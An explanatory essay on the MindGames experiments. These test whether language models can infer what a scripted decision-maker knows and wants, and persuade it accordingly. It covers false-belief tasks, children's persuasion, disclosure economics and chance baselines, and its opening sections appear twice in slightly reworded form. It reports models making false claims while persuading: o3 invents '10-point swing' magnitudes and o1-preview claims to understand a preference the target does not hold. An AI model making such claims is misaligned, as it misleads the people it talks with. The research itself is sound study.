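# Persuasion games as tests of machine theory of mind: can a language model infer what a decision-maker knows and wants well enough to change its choice?

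## Predicting a mind and changing a mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand and predict behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. People use it when they try to change what someone else does. To persuade a friend to go vegan, it helps to know whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the climate or spends a lot of time cooking, because an argument that persuades one friend may not persuade another. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that good persuasion can require finding out what the other person values and fitting the argument to it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an argument for veganism in seconds, but this doesn't show whether it can work out which argument a particular listener needs. Psychologists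 have tested theory of mind for more than forty years, but mostly with tasks that don't show whether someone has this ability.

### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner introduced the standard task in 1983, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave it its best-known form two years later. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, someone moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, since Sally still believes the marble is there. Many three-year-olds answer "the box", but children generally start answering correctly during the preschool years. Because Sally's belief is false, a child who merely reports where the marble is will get the answer wrong.

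A child can still answer correctly without thinking about beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer, the basket, every time. Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021), in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, argue that young children pass with a cruder rule, that seeing leads to knowing. The child reasons that Sally cannot see the marble now, so she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. This happens to be correct when the marble has been moved, but if nobody moves it while Sally is out, a child who follows the rule should still expect her to get it wrong. Fabricius and colleagues hold that this is why young children fail tasks about true beliefs.

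The child in these experiments also only watches Sally, who never responds to the child and whose actions don't depend on anything the child says. People mostly use theory of mind while interacting with each other, and the 2025 MindGames paper by Moore and colleagues cites evidence that observing and interacting differ at the neural level. I would not rely much on the neural evidence because it is mixed.

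## Predicting a mind and changing a mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand and predict behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. People use it when they try to change what someone else does. To persuade a friend to go vegan, it helps to know whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the climate or spends a lot of time cooking, because an argument that persuades one friend may not persuade another. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* to show that good persuasion can require finding out what the other person values and then fitting the argument to it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce an argument for veganism in seconds. Can it also work out which argument a particular listener needs? Psychologists have tested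 theory of mind for more than forty years, but mostly with tasks that don't answer that question.

### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner introduced the standard task in 1983, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues took it up two years later. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, someone moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, since Sally still believes the marble is there, so a child who merely reports where the marble is will get it wrong. Many three-year-olds answer "the box", but children generally start answering correctly during the preschool years.

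A child can still predict where Sally will look without thinking about beliefs. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the basket every time, as Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* In *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021) argue that young children pass with a cruder rule, that seeing leads to knowing. Sally cannot see the marble now, so she does not know where it is, so she will go to the wrong place, which happens to be the correct answer. If the marble stays in the basket while Sally is out, a child who follows this rule should still expect her to get it wrong. Fabricius and colleagues hold that young children do fail such true-belief tasks, and for this reason.

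The child also only watches Sally, who never talks back and whose actions don't depend on what the child says. People mostly use theory of mind in interactions they take part in. In support of this distinction, Moore and colleagues cite work showing that watching and taking part differ at the neural level. But Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, review imaging studies in which the same brain regions become active when people predict a character's actions and when they plan their own around someone else's thoughts. They add that few studies compare the two activities directly.

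Ho and colleagues themselves object to what the task measures. Since Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, researchers have treated the ability mainly as a means of prediction. Ho and colleagues compare this to treating a theory of cooking as a way to guess what will come out of the kitchen. People use what they know about minds to change them, just as cooks use what they know to make dinner.

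### Planning theory of mind

In an example from Ho and colleagues, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace has two ways to predict that he will walk north.

She might use a causal model, which represents mental states as causes of behaviour. Harold saw the truck in the north lot, so he believes it is there, and he goes north because he also wants Lebanese food. Or she might use an associative model, which links observed cues to behaviour without representing those causes. When Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. Both models give the same prediction here, but their predictions differ when something new happens. Grace may learn from past lunchtimes how Harold reacts to an empty parking lot, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla or his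 grandmother there.

Now suppose that Grace wants Harold to find the truck. Harold uses the building's south door only when he thinks the truck is in the south lot, so anyone who sees him leave by that door can safely bet that he is heading south. It would be useless for Grace to urge him through it. He would step outside, turn round and walk north, his belief unchanged. The distinction is the one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl draws between observing and intervening. In his notation,

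P(goes south | uses south door) is high, while P(goes south | do(uses south door)) is low,

where "do" means that somebody brings the event about instead of waiting to see it. An associative model supplies only the quantity on the left. To choose an action, Grace needs the one on the right, and for that she has to know that the belief is what drives Harold's route. So she tells him to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck.

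In a harder version of the example, Grace wants Harold to find the food truck without tipping off their officemate Luke, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so he goes to the lot alone and finds the truck. Grace could hardly have learned this plan from a record of past lunchtimes, since news about T-shirts does not ordinarily lead anyone to a food truck. She can construct it because she can reason separately about what each man believes and what each man wants.

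Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to use an understanding of how mental states cause behaviour to plan how to change someone's mental states, and so their behaviour. Ho and colleagues reserve "theory of mind" for causal models, while Moore and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, also speak of an "associative" theory of mind.

Planning takes more work than predicting. A predictor can stop once the most likely outcome is clear, but a planner usually wants an outcome that would not otherwise happen. The planner has to search a very large set of possible actions for one that would bring it about, keeping several in mind to compare them. According to Ho and colleagues, people can do this because their models of other minds leave out most of the detail. For example, Grace might think of Harold only as wanting Lebanese food, leaving out how badly he wants it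 and why. This simplification lets her see that a rumour of food poisoning and a large pizza would have much the same effect on where he goes.

People can also influence each other without a plan. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may start using it more often around him without considering what he thinks. Ho and colleagues call this a habit, an action that someone repeats because it has worked before, and they suspect that habits account for a large share of everyday influence. Habits complicate tests for planning, and Ho and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell whether someone who changed another person's reaction used theory of mind or habit. An experimenter's best option is to use unfamiliar situations, since habits work best in situations that resemble earlier ones.

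### Children who fit arguments to listeners

Developmental psychologists had already gone beyond the Sally-Anne test. In "active helping" experiments, a child participates by helping an adult who is struggling to open one of two boxes. In the "strange stories" task, children explain why a character bluffed or spoke sarcastically, and they have to cite mental states as the reasons. Moore and colleagues object that the helping tasks do not target causal understanding and that the child only observes in the stories task. They think children's persuasion tasks most clearly combine participation with causal understanding.

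Many of these tests are modeled on an experiment that Bartsch and London published in 2000. Children aged 4 to 12 chose the argument they thought most likely to persuade a story character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) reports that children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks were also better at picking the argument that addressed the mother's own view.

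Kołodziejczyk (2012), in *Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego* ("Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument"), reports two Polish studies based on the same stories. The first tested 165 children aged 4 to 8. In one story, a girl called Basia wants a puppy. Her father thinks it may wreck the furniture when everyone is out, and her mother thinks it will be too noisy. The child says what Basia should tell each parent, and scores a point for each reply that addresses that parent's worry. Two stories worked this way. In four others, the child chose between two ready-made arguments, such as one that addressed the mother's worry and one that addressed the father's.

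Four-year-olds earned 14% of the available points when they had to invent an argument and 62% when they could choose one, a task on which guessing would earn 50%. Seven-year-olds earned 81% for inventing and 85% for choosing. Children who understood false beliefs did better even after Kołodziejczyk allowed for age, though the link was modest, with a correlation of 0.31 for inventing arguments and 0.23 for choosing them.

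The evidence for that link is mixed. Kołodziejczyk reports that a 2007 follow-up by Bartsch, London and Campbell found no relation between understanding false beliefs and choosing a fitting argument, and that many children who passed the false-belief task ignored the listener's stated doubt. Barajas and colleagues cite the same follow-up as showing a relation, but Kołodziejczyk's account is more specific. If it is right, some children can predict what a false belief will make a person do but don't use that belief when they argue.

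Other researchers let children argue freely. Peterson and colleagues (2018) found that children who were better at recognising hidden emotions and sarcasm produced a wider variety of arguments. Barajas and colleagues asked 143 children aged 6 to 12 to persuade a friend's mother to give them the last slice of birthday cake. An experimenter played the mother and kept asking for new arguments, up to three in total. Children's scores on tasks about emotions predicted how varied and well aimed their arguments were, but their scores on tasks about beliefs and knowledge did not. However, the researchers rated only what each child said, and no child could actually win or lose the cake.

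Forced choices have a more basic drawback for comparing adults with each other or with machines. Seven-year-olds already score 85% when choosing between two options, which leaves adults little room to differ. The story also tells the child that the mother dislikes noise, so the child can skip the hardest part of the task, which is realizing that it would help to ask what she thinks and then asking.

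### Language models and stock arguments

Research on language models began with the predictive tasks. Early studies, including Kosinski's, found that models correctly answered questions about written false-belief stories, and some researchers took this as a sign of a latent theory of mind. Ullman and others then altered the stories slightly, and accuracy fell sharply. Moore and colleagues describe the resulting suspicion that the models had picked up superficial patterns common to such stories and did not represent what the characters believed. Researchers responded with larger, newer sets of questions. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) used newly handwritten questions about nested mental states, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4, a model from 2023, matched adults overall and beat them on questions with six levels of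 nesting. New questions reduce the worry about memorised answers, but the model, like a child taking a false-belief test, is still answering questions about people it cannot affect.

In many experiments, people have changed their views on policies, conspiracy theories or purchases after talking with a language model. Most of these experiments measure a person's opinion before and after the conversation, which suits their purpose of studying influence. They are a poor way to study theory of mind, however, because an argument can succeed even if the persuader has no idea what the listener knows or wants.

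In the vegan diet example, if half of all listeners care enough about animals to be moved by a good argument about farming, a persuader who recites that argument to everyone will convert half the audience without knowing anything about them. Adding a paragraph on the climate and another on quick recipes will convert more people, still without any attention to who is listening. In Ho and colleagues' terms, a stock argument like this is closer to a habit than to a plan. A language model has absorbed many such arguments, and the rhetorical techniques used with them, from its training text. It may also persuade by supplying facts that the listener had not heard.

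Failure to persuade is just as hard to interpret. A persuader may understand that a friend loves cheese and has no interest in the climate, and fail to change the friend's mind because of those preferences.

The two kinds of persuader would perform differently on a set of listeners who need different arguments and who keep their original choice when they hear the wrong one. The animal-welfare speech would work only on the listeners it suits, and a persuader could do well across the whole set only by finding out which listener needs which argument. Real listeners seldom behave this way, since they may be swayed by confidence, fluency or the amount of information. In the two MindGames papers, Moore and colleagues therefore began with an artificial listener, a program whose knowledge and preferences vary from game to game and which changes its choice only when the facts it receives give it reason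 to.

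## How the game is built

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C, by text, and the target chooses one when the conversation ends. Moore and colleagues tell the persuader which proposal to argue for, and human persuaders earn an extra dollar each time the target chooses it.

Each proposal can increase, decrease or have no effect on each of three attributes. In a story about AI policy, the attributes are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. With three proposals, this makes nine facts. The persuader sees all nine from the start, but the target knows only five.

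The persuader writes first and sends eight messages of up to 300 characters, and the target replies to each one. The game never ends early, so a persuader who wins the target over with the second message still has six more to send and can lose the target again by mentioning the wrong fact.

The four other cover stories are about settling the Moon, ocean energy, education reform and a school that may stop serving meat. A persuader can infer little from the story about what the target wants, because the target's preferences vary from game to game and need not resemble a person's. In one game printed in Moore and colleagues' 2026 paper, the target dislikes student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, so a persuader who assumes it wants students to do well will choose the wrong facts.

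### How the target chooses

The target's preferences are three numbers, one for each attribute: +1 if it likes the attribute, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. Effects work the same way, with +1 for an increase, −1 for a decrease and 0 for no effect. To value a proposal, the program multiplies each effect by the matching preference and adds up the results:

V(p) = Σ v(a) × u(p, a), summed over the attributes a for which the target knows the effect of proposal p.

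Here v(a) is the target's preference for attribute a, and u(p, a) is the effect of proposal p on that attribute. The target prefers the proposal with the highest total. An effect the target doesn't know about adds nothing to the total, as if the proposal didn't change that attribute.

Moore and colleagues gave every game the same structure. The target starts with five facts and prefers C. It switches to A, the persuader's choice, if it learns two particular facts of the four it is missing, but to B if it learns all four. The persuader therefore loses if it reveals nothing or everything. The letters change from game to game. The researchers found suitable games with a constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying a list of conditions. The solver produced 10,000 games, and they drew 100 at random. They chose three attributes because two would have allowed only 56 possible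 games, while three allow tens of thousands.

In one such game, set in the AI policy story, the target likes safety and speed and is indifferent to trust. The persuader cares only about trust and wants proposal A because only A increases it. An asterisk marks a fact that the target does not know.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total at the start | Total after two disclosures (A on safety, C on speed) | Total after all four disclosures |
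|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target prefers C at the start because it knows that C increases safety and knows of nothing it likes about A or B. To win, the persuader has to disclose that A also increases safety and that C slows development. A's score then rises to 1, C's drops to 0, and the target switches to A. If the persuader also discloses that B increases both safety and speed, B's score reaches 2 and the persuader can no longer win, because A never gets above 1 and nobody can take back a fact once the target has it. Moore and colleagues call this position a "sink state".

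The persuader wants A because it increases trust, but this argument would not sway the target, who already knows that A increases trust and gives trust no weight. The winning pair of facts would not work on every target. Learning that C slows development would make C more attractive to a target who disliked speed.

The persuader could disclose the four missing facts in sixteen combinations, including silence. Only the pair above makes A the sole leader. If the persuader adds one of B's two facts, A and B tie at 1, and the target stays with A if it has already switched. If the persuader adds the other, B wins. Counting all the facts, the target would be better off with A, which totals 1, than with C, which totals 0, but it would be best off with B.

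According to Moore and colleagues, the game needs at least three proposals. The persuader and the target must start out preferring different ones, A and C, and the third, B, is needed so that a persuader who simply tells the target everything will fail. Two proposals could also achieve this if the facts the target lacks, taken together, favoured C. But with only two, any point against C helps A, whereas with three it can lead the target to B. For example, if the persuader discloses that C slows development and also that B increases safety, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, and the target chooses B.

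### The scripted target

The target is an ordinary program that makes the choice itself and uses a language model only to interpret messages. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, lists the facts and appeals in each message. An appeal can be about preferences ("How much do you like attribute A?"), information ("What do you know about proposal A?") or the choice itself ("What is your preferred proposal?"). The program then updates its totals and builds a reply from stock sentences. The reply only repeats the facts the program has just received and answers the persuader's questions.

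In the game with the target who dislikes student achievement, a person argued for A in the hidden condition. The person first asked what the target was choosing, and it said it preferred C. The person's second question was about its likes and dislikes, and the target listed its three dislikes. In the fourth message, the person pointed out that C increases economic competitiveness, whereas A decreases it. The person then asked whether A wasn't the better choice, and the target said it now preferred A.

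If a message contains no disclosure and no appeal, the target sends a stock reply that begins "I am a perfectly rational agent" and explains that it will answer questions about what it knows or likes. This is the hint that a persuader in the hidden condition needs most, but a persuader who discloses something in every message will never see it. In one game that Moore and colleagues print, the persuader was o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning model", which generates long reasoning before it answers. It asked about the target's preferences only in its seventh message, immediately after receiving this reply, and by then the target had already switched to A. Two messages earlier, o1-preview had said that it understood how important public trust was to the target, which in fact disliked public trust.

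When two proposals tie, the target keeps the one it preferred first. In another of the printed games, a person arguing for C told the target that C would decrease teacher satisfaction. The target disliked teacher satisfaction, so this brought C level with B, its current favourite. The person twice suggested settling on C, and both times the target reported a tie and stayed with B. It switched only when the person added that B would increase teacher satisfaction.

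As Moore and colleagues note, this rule makes the game harder because the persuader has to disclose more. In the worked example, A's effect on safety is enough to bring A level with C. A target that broke ties in the persuader's favour would switch at that point, and the persuader could win without saying anything about C.

Persuaders cannot give the target false information about the proposals. Moore and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to record what a message claims even when it is untrue, which presumably lets the program compare the claim with the real value. Persuaders can still invent things outside the nine facts, but this doesn't help them. In one game, OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 told the target that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing" while its effects on speed and trust were about 3 points each. The game has no such magnitudes, only increases, decreases and no effect.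 In the same message, o3 also asked what the target disliked. The target replied by listing its dislikes, and o3 lost.

To check the classifier, GPT-4o, for the 2026 paper, one person labelled 74 messages, drawn at random from the 9,088 in the paper's three experiments, for whether each contained a disclosure and whether it contained an appeal. GPT-4o agreed with the person on 89% of the disclosure labels and 95% of the appeal labels. Almost all of its errors were omissions. It missed 8 of the 34 messages in which the person found a disclosure and 3 of the 17 in which the person found an appeal.

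When GPT-4o misses a disclosure, the target doesn't learn the fact, and when it misses an appeal, the target doesn't answer the question. The target normally repeats every fact it takes in, so an attentive persuader can notice either kind of miss and rephrase the message. A miss can even help if the persuader should have kept the fact quiet. But a miss rate of nearly a quarter for disclosures is high for a game that depends on two facts. The check also measures only whether GPT-4o noticed that a message disclosed something, not whether it identified the right proposal and attribute. Since the sample includes messages to human targets, the error rate with the scripted target could be higher or lower.

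The scripted target is an odd conversation partner. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers normally cooperate, which includes offering relevant information without being asked. People who reject a proposal usually give a reason, or at least sound unhappy about one part of it, but the target does neither. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may put a persuader who relies on such cues at a disadvantage, and that language models learn mostly from cooperative human conversation. They accept the artificial setup for the sake of control. In the 2025 paper, they compare the game to the false-belief task, which is also far from everyday life, and argue that researchers can loosen the conditions once a strict test has isolated the ability.

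### The revealed and hidden conditions

In the revealed condition, the persuader's screen has a section headed "What the other player knows", which shows the facts the target has and its preference on each attribute. The hidden condition omits this section. The proposals, the target's program, the instructions and the number of messages are the same in both conditions.

A persuader in the revealed condition can therefore win with one message. In the worked example, the persuader can see that the target likes safety and speed, and that the target doesn't know about A's effect on safety or C's effect on speed. The persuader still has to work out that disclosing these two facts is enough and that the facts about B must stay secret. It may also ask questions, but it has already been shown the answers.

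In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out what the target prefers and which facts it lacks before doing the same calculation. The target may like, dislike or be indifferent to each of three attributes, which allows 27 sets of preferences. It lacks four of the nine facts, which allows 126 sets of missing facts. That makes 3,402 combinations before the game's conditions rule any out. A persuader who discloses facts at random will win at most about 7.5% of the time.

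The persuader can close this gap with two questions. The target discloses all three preferences when asked how it feels about the attributes, and all five facts when asked what it knows about the proposals. GPT-4o can register several appeals in one message, so the persuader can ask both questions in the first of its eight messages. It then has the same information as a persuader in the revealed condition, with seven messages left. The message limit therefore doesn't explain why the hidden condition is hard.

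A persuader could also learn by trial and error, disclosing one fact at a time and asking after each whether the target's choice has changed. This is riskier, because a disclosed fact can't be taken back. The target also reports only how it ranks the proposals, including any ties, so some disclosures change the totals without changing the answer.

Moore and colleagues tell persuaders that the target will choose the proposal that best fits its likes and dislikes, given what it knows. They add that the target may have any preferences, may not know everything about the proposals, and may change its mind if certain information is revealed. Persuaders in both conditions therefore learn in advance how beliefs and desires produce the target's choice. The instructions don't mention asking questions, so in the hidden condition, unlike in the persuasion stories for children, the persuader has to realise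 that it should ask what the target knows and wants.

Moore and colleagues count up to seventeen pieces of information to keep track of in either condition, which matches the sum of the nine facts, the five that the target knows and its three preferences. This memory load affects people and language models differently, and the models can also write out a short plan before each message. For people, the comparison between conditions is slightly less well controlled than the design suggests, because Moore and colleagues first ran both conditions at the same time but had to repeat the revealed one later after an error.

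### Silence as bad news

Economists analysed conversations like this long before anyone tried them on language models. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but he can be vague. If he says the box holds at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. The seller cannot gain from being vague, so he may as well give the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again and so has the strongest motive to mislead.

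*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) introduced the term "persuasion game" for encounters in which an interested party tries to influence a decision-maker by choosing what information to provide. In its main example, a salesman can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport any. The buyer can tell when the salesman has withheld something. Milgrom proves that the buyer will assume anything missing is bad, which he calls "extreme skepticism", and that the salesman will then disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

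The proof is short. Write θ for the quality of the product, x for the salesman's data and r(x) for what he reports. He always has the option of handing over all the data, so he will only make a report that leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy forms estimates that are correct on average, so both sides of the inequality average to the product's expected quality. If the left side is never larger than the right and their averages are equal, they must be equal in every case, so the buyer ends up with the same estimate as if she had seen everything.

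Selective reporting doesn't have to fool a buyer who has time to take in only a limited number of facts. Milgrom describes an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which the salesman reports his most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported.

Like Grossman's and Milgrom's models, MindGames bans lying and has a persuader who knows all the facts, but its target reasons very differently from their buyers. Suppose the target in the worked example were sceptical, and the persuader, arguing for A, disclosed A's effect on safety and C's effect on speed. The target would notice that it still knew nothing about B's effects on safety and speed. If B did badly on either, the persuader could have said so without weakening the case for A. The target would conclude that B probably does well on both,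 give it a total of 2 and choose it, as it would if it knew all nine facts.

The same reasoning would make every game unwinnable, however well the persuader understood what the target knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues built every game so that B comes out ahead when all the facts are known. If a target accepted A only when A would come out ahead whatever the undisclosed facts were, it would never accept A, because the true facts are among those possibilities.

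The actual target infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out. It counts an undisclosed effect as zero and takes everything the persuader discloses at face value, which is why Moore and colleagues call it "naively rational". This makes the game winnable, but it also removes a part of theory of mind that persuasion often requires. A salesman, for example, has to consider what the customer thinks of him and whether his enthusiasm for one product will make her wonder about the others. The persuader in MindGames can ignore this because the target isn't designed to judge the persuader.

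Scepticism has limits in the economic theory too, because the full-disclosure result depends on the buyer knowing that the seller is informed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose information about quality is sometimes inconclusive. He says so when he knows the product is good and keeps quiet when he knows it is bad, so the buyer can't tell a seller with bad news from one who found out nothing. Some information then stays hidden even though everyone reasons correctly. Similarly, a person in the target's place who didn't know that the persuader had all nine facts could mistake some silences for ignorance.

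Real people are often less sceptical than the theory requires, even in simple settings. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what the senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. The scripted target therefore exaggerates a weakness that many people have. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

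## What counts as better than chance

The scripted target chooses among three proposals, but not at random, so a persuader with no idea what to say can't be assumed to win a third of the time. A persuader who discloses nothing or everything always loses, so one who wins 20% of the time may be doing something right.

Moore and colleagues therefore calculate chance as the win rate of a hypothetical persuader who sees all nine facts, picks at random which ones to disclose and ignores the target.

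### Disclosing facts at random

The persuader needs two of the nine facts to win. Another two spoil the result, and the remaining five make no difference because the target already has them. The random persuader draws a fact n times and may draw the same one more than once. Moore and colleagues count a win if the draws include both needed facts and neither spoiling fact.

A single draw misses the spoiling facts with probability 7/9, so all n draws miss them with probability (7/9)^n. Suppose this happens. Every draw then came from the other seven facts, and the chance that a particular needed fact never came up is (6/7)^n. There are two needed facts, so subtract this from 1 twice. That removes the cases in which both are missing twice over, so add them back once. Their probability is (5/7)^n. Altogether:

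P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

For six draws, (7/9)^6 is 0.221, (6/7)^6 is 0.397 and (5/7)^6 is 0.133, which gives

P(win) = 0.221 × (1 − 0.793 + 0.133) = 0.221 × 0.340 = 0.075.

The random persuader avoids both spoiling facts about 22% of the time, and in about a third of those cases it also discloses both needed facts. No other number of draws succeeds more often, because with fewer draws the persuader tends to miss a needed fact and with more it tends to disclose a spoiling one.

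| Number of draws | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 2.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 4.9% |

The 7.5% figure is thus the best a random persuader can do. A score of 5% is not necessarily worse than random, because a random persuader would get about 5% with either three or ten draws.

The chance win rate depends little on how the persuader randomizes. A persuader who discloses four or five of the nine facts at random, without repeating any, wins 7.9% of the time. One who tosses a coin for each of the four missing facts wins 6.3% of the time (one in sixteen). The rate depends much more on the assumption that disclosing either spoiling fact loses the game.

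### The 10% and 7.5% thresholds

In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues drew the 7.5% line on their charts but tested scores against 10%, which they called a generous baseline. In 2026 the researchers used 10% again when they tested o3 against the scripted target. They then switched to 7.5% for two experiments in which people played the target. They reported that the change did not materially affect their conclusions.

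The choice of threshold affects only a narrow range of scores. The researchers aimed for about 200 games per condition against the scripted target. If the games were independent, a persuader would need about 29 wins out of 200 (14.5%) to be reliably above 10%, and about 23 (11.5%) to be reliably above 7.5%.

The games are not independent, however, because each person played up to five of them and all the games share five cover stories. The researchers therefore used binomial mixed-effects models. They are "binomial" because each game counts as a win or a loss, and "mixed-effects" because they estimate an overall success rate while allowing some groups of games to be easier than others. If a persuader wins often in the school-lunch story and almost never elsewhere, this counts as weaker evidence of general ability than the same number of wins spread over all five stories.

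The 2025 models allowed only for differences between stories, while the 2026 models also allowed for differences between people. The 2026 approach is better because Moore and colleagues found that some people never won and others won every game they played. Five wins by one talented player are weaker evidence about people in general than five wins by five players, so the 2025 analysis probably overstates how precisely it measured human performance. Humans scored 29% in the hidden condition, far enough above 10% that I don't expect correcting for this to change the verdict.

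### Ties

The formula counts a game as lost once the persuader discloses either spoiling fact. This is too strict for the worked example in the previous section. In that example, the needed facts are that A increases safety and that C slows development, and the spoiling facts are that B increases safety and that B increases speed.

If the persuader has already disclosed both needed facts and the target has switched to A, adding that B increases safety only produces a tie, so the persuader still wins.

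The persuader can lose the game by revealing the same three facts in a different order. If it starts with C's effect on speed, all three proposals are tied at 0 and the target stays with C. If it then reveals that B increases safety, B moves ahead and the target switches to B. Revealing last that A increases safety only ties A with B, and the target stays with B.

This changes the baseline considerably. Six random draws have a 12.6% chance of including both needed facts and exactly one of the spoiling facts, and the formula counts all of these games as losses. If the persuader sends one fact per message, the target ends up choosing A in a third of these games and B in another third. In the remaining third, the fact about C's effect on speed comes last, which leaves A and B tied if the target has not previously chosen either. The tie rule the researchers describe doesn't settle this case.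 The random persuader therefore wins the worked example between 12% and 16% of the time, depending on how the program handles the tie.

Even the lower figure is above the "generous" 10%. The worked example isn't a rare exception, since the researchers' own example has the same margins between the proposals. Moore and colleagues say that empirical estimates confirm their formula, but they don't say whether they obtained these by running a random persuader against the actual target. That would be the best way to set the baseline, because it would account for ties in all 100 games. Until someone does this, a score between 10% and 16% is weak evidence that a model persuades better than chance.

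Ties matter even more when a person plays the target. In one of the 2026 experiments, the researchers assigned preferences to human targets and told them to choose the best proposal, but didn't tell them what to do when two proposals were equally good. Some may have sided with the persuader, since they lost nothing by doing so. If the target resolved every tie in the persuader's favor, six random draws would win the worked example 47% of the time. Revealing A's effect on safety would usually be enough to win, unless both of B's advantages were revealed too. The 7.5% baseline applies to the scripted target, so a persuader facing human targets can exceed it by a wide margin without any planning.

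### Winning without asking about preferences

The researchers treat an above-chance score in the hidden condition as a signature of planning theory of mind, but they concede in the 2026 paper that beating a baseline of random disclosure does not rule out simple heuristics. They report no test of the two heuristics below, but how each would do can be worked out by hand.

The first is trial and error. The persuader discloses one new fact per message, in random order, and asks each time which proposal the target now prefers. Once the target answers A, the persuader stops disclosing facts and spends the remaining messages on small talk. It never asks what the target likes or already knows.

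If disclosing either spoiling fact loses the game, a persuader that discloses facts one at a time in random order wins whenever both needed facts come up before either spoiling fact. Where the five irrelevant facts fall doesn't matter. The first two of the four important facts are equally likely to be any of six pairs, and only one is the needed pair, so the persuader wins 1 time in 6, or about 17%. Eight messages are always enough, because in a winning order the target switches after at most seven of the nine facts.

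Over 200 games, such a persuader would win about 33 on average, more than the roughly 29 it needs to beat the 10% threshold. It would therefore usually pass as better than chance with no knowledge of the target's preferences. Ties can raise its success rate further. In the worked example, the rate is between 17% and 33%, again depending on how the program chooses between two tied proposals that are both new to it.

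A persuader using trial and error doesn't need to work out why a particular fact changed the target's mind. It could treat the target like a combination lock, trying different sets of facts until one works. It does assume that facts can change the target's choice, which might count as a little theory of mind, but the game's instructions supply that assumption.

The second heuristic requires only one question. The persuader asks which proposal the target currently prefers, discloses everything about that proposal and about A, and never mentions the third proposal. This resembles a sales pitch in which a salesman compares his product only with the one the customer already has in mind.

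In the worked example, the pitch wins every time because it includes both needed facts and leaves out the spoiling facts, which are both about B. It also wins one of the games that Moore and colleagues print, in which o1-preview asked about the target's preferences only in its seventh message. Once the target in that game knows everything about A and C, A totals 0 while B and C total −1 each. o1-preview played much like the pitch, discussing only A and C, and after its second message the target had all the facts it needed to switch.

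The pitch would fail in the game in which o3 invented a "10-point swing". The target disliked safety, speed and trust. Proposal A reduced safety but increased speed and trust, so its full total was −1. Proposal C increased safety and reduced trust, which cancel out, so its total was at least −1 whatever it did to speed. With everything about A and C disclosed, A could at best tie with C, which the target already preferred. To win, the persuader had to withhold a drawback of A or an advantage of C, and it can't tell which facts are drawbacks without knowing the target's preferences.

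These two games don't show how often the pitch would win across all 100. If it won only a few, the researchers' reading of the hidden condition would be better supported, but if it won half, a persuader could beat the average person without learning anything about what the target wants. The code and data are public, so the win rate would be easy to check. A mixture of the two heuristics is also worth testing. The persuader would disclose facts about A and C one at a time and stop when the target switches. This would win the worked example every time, and it might win some games in which A has a hidden drawback, if the drawback came up late.

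Moore and colleagues blocked the most obvious shortcuts, such as describing only A, but that is not enough to show that a successful persuader has understood the target.

### Comparing the two conditions

In the revealed condition, the persuader is told what the decision-maker knows and wants. A high score there shows that it can use this information to work out which facts will change the decision-maker's choice and which to withhold. It doesn't show that the persuader would have thought to find out the information itself.

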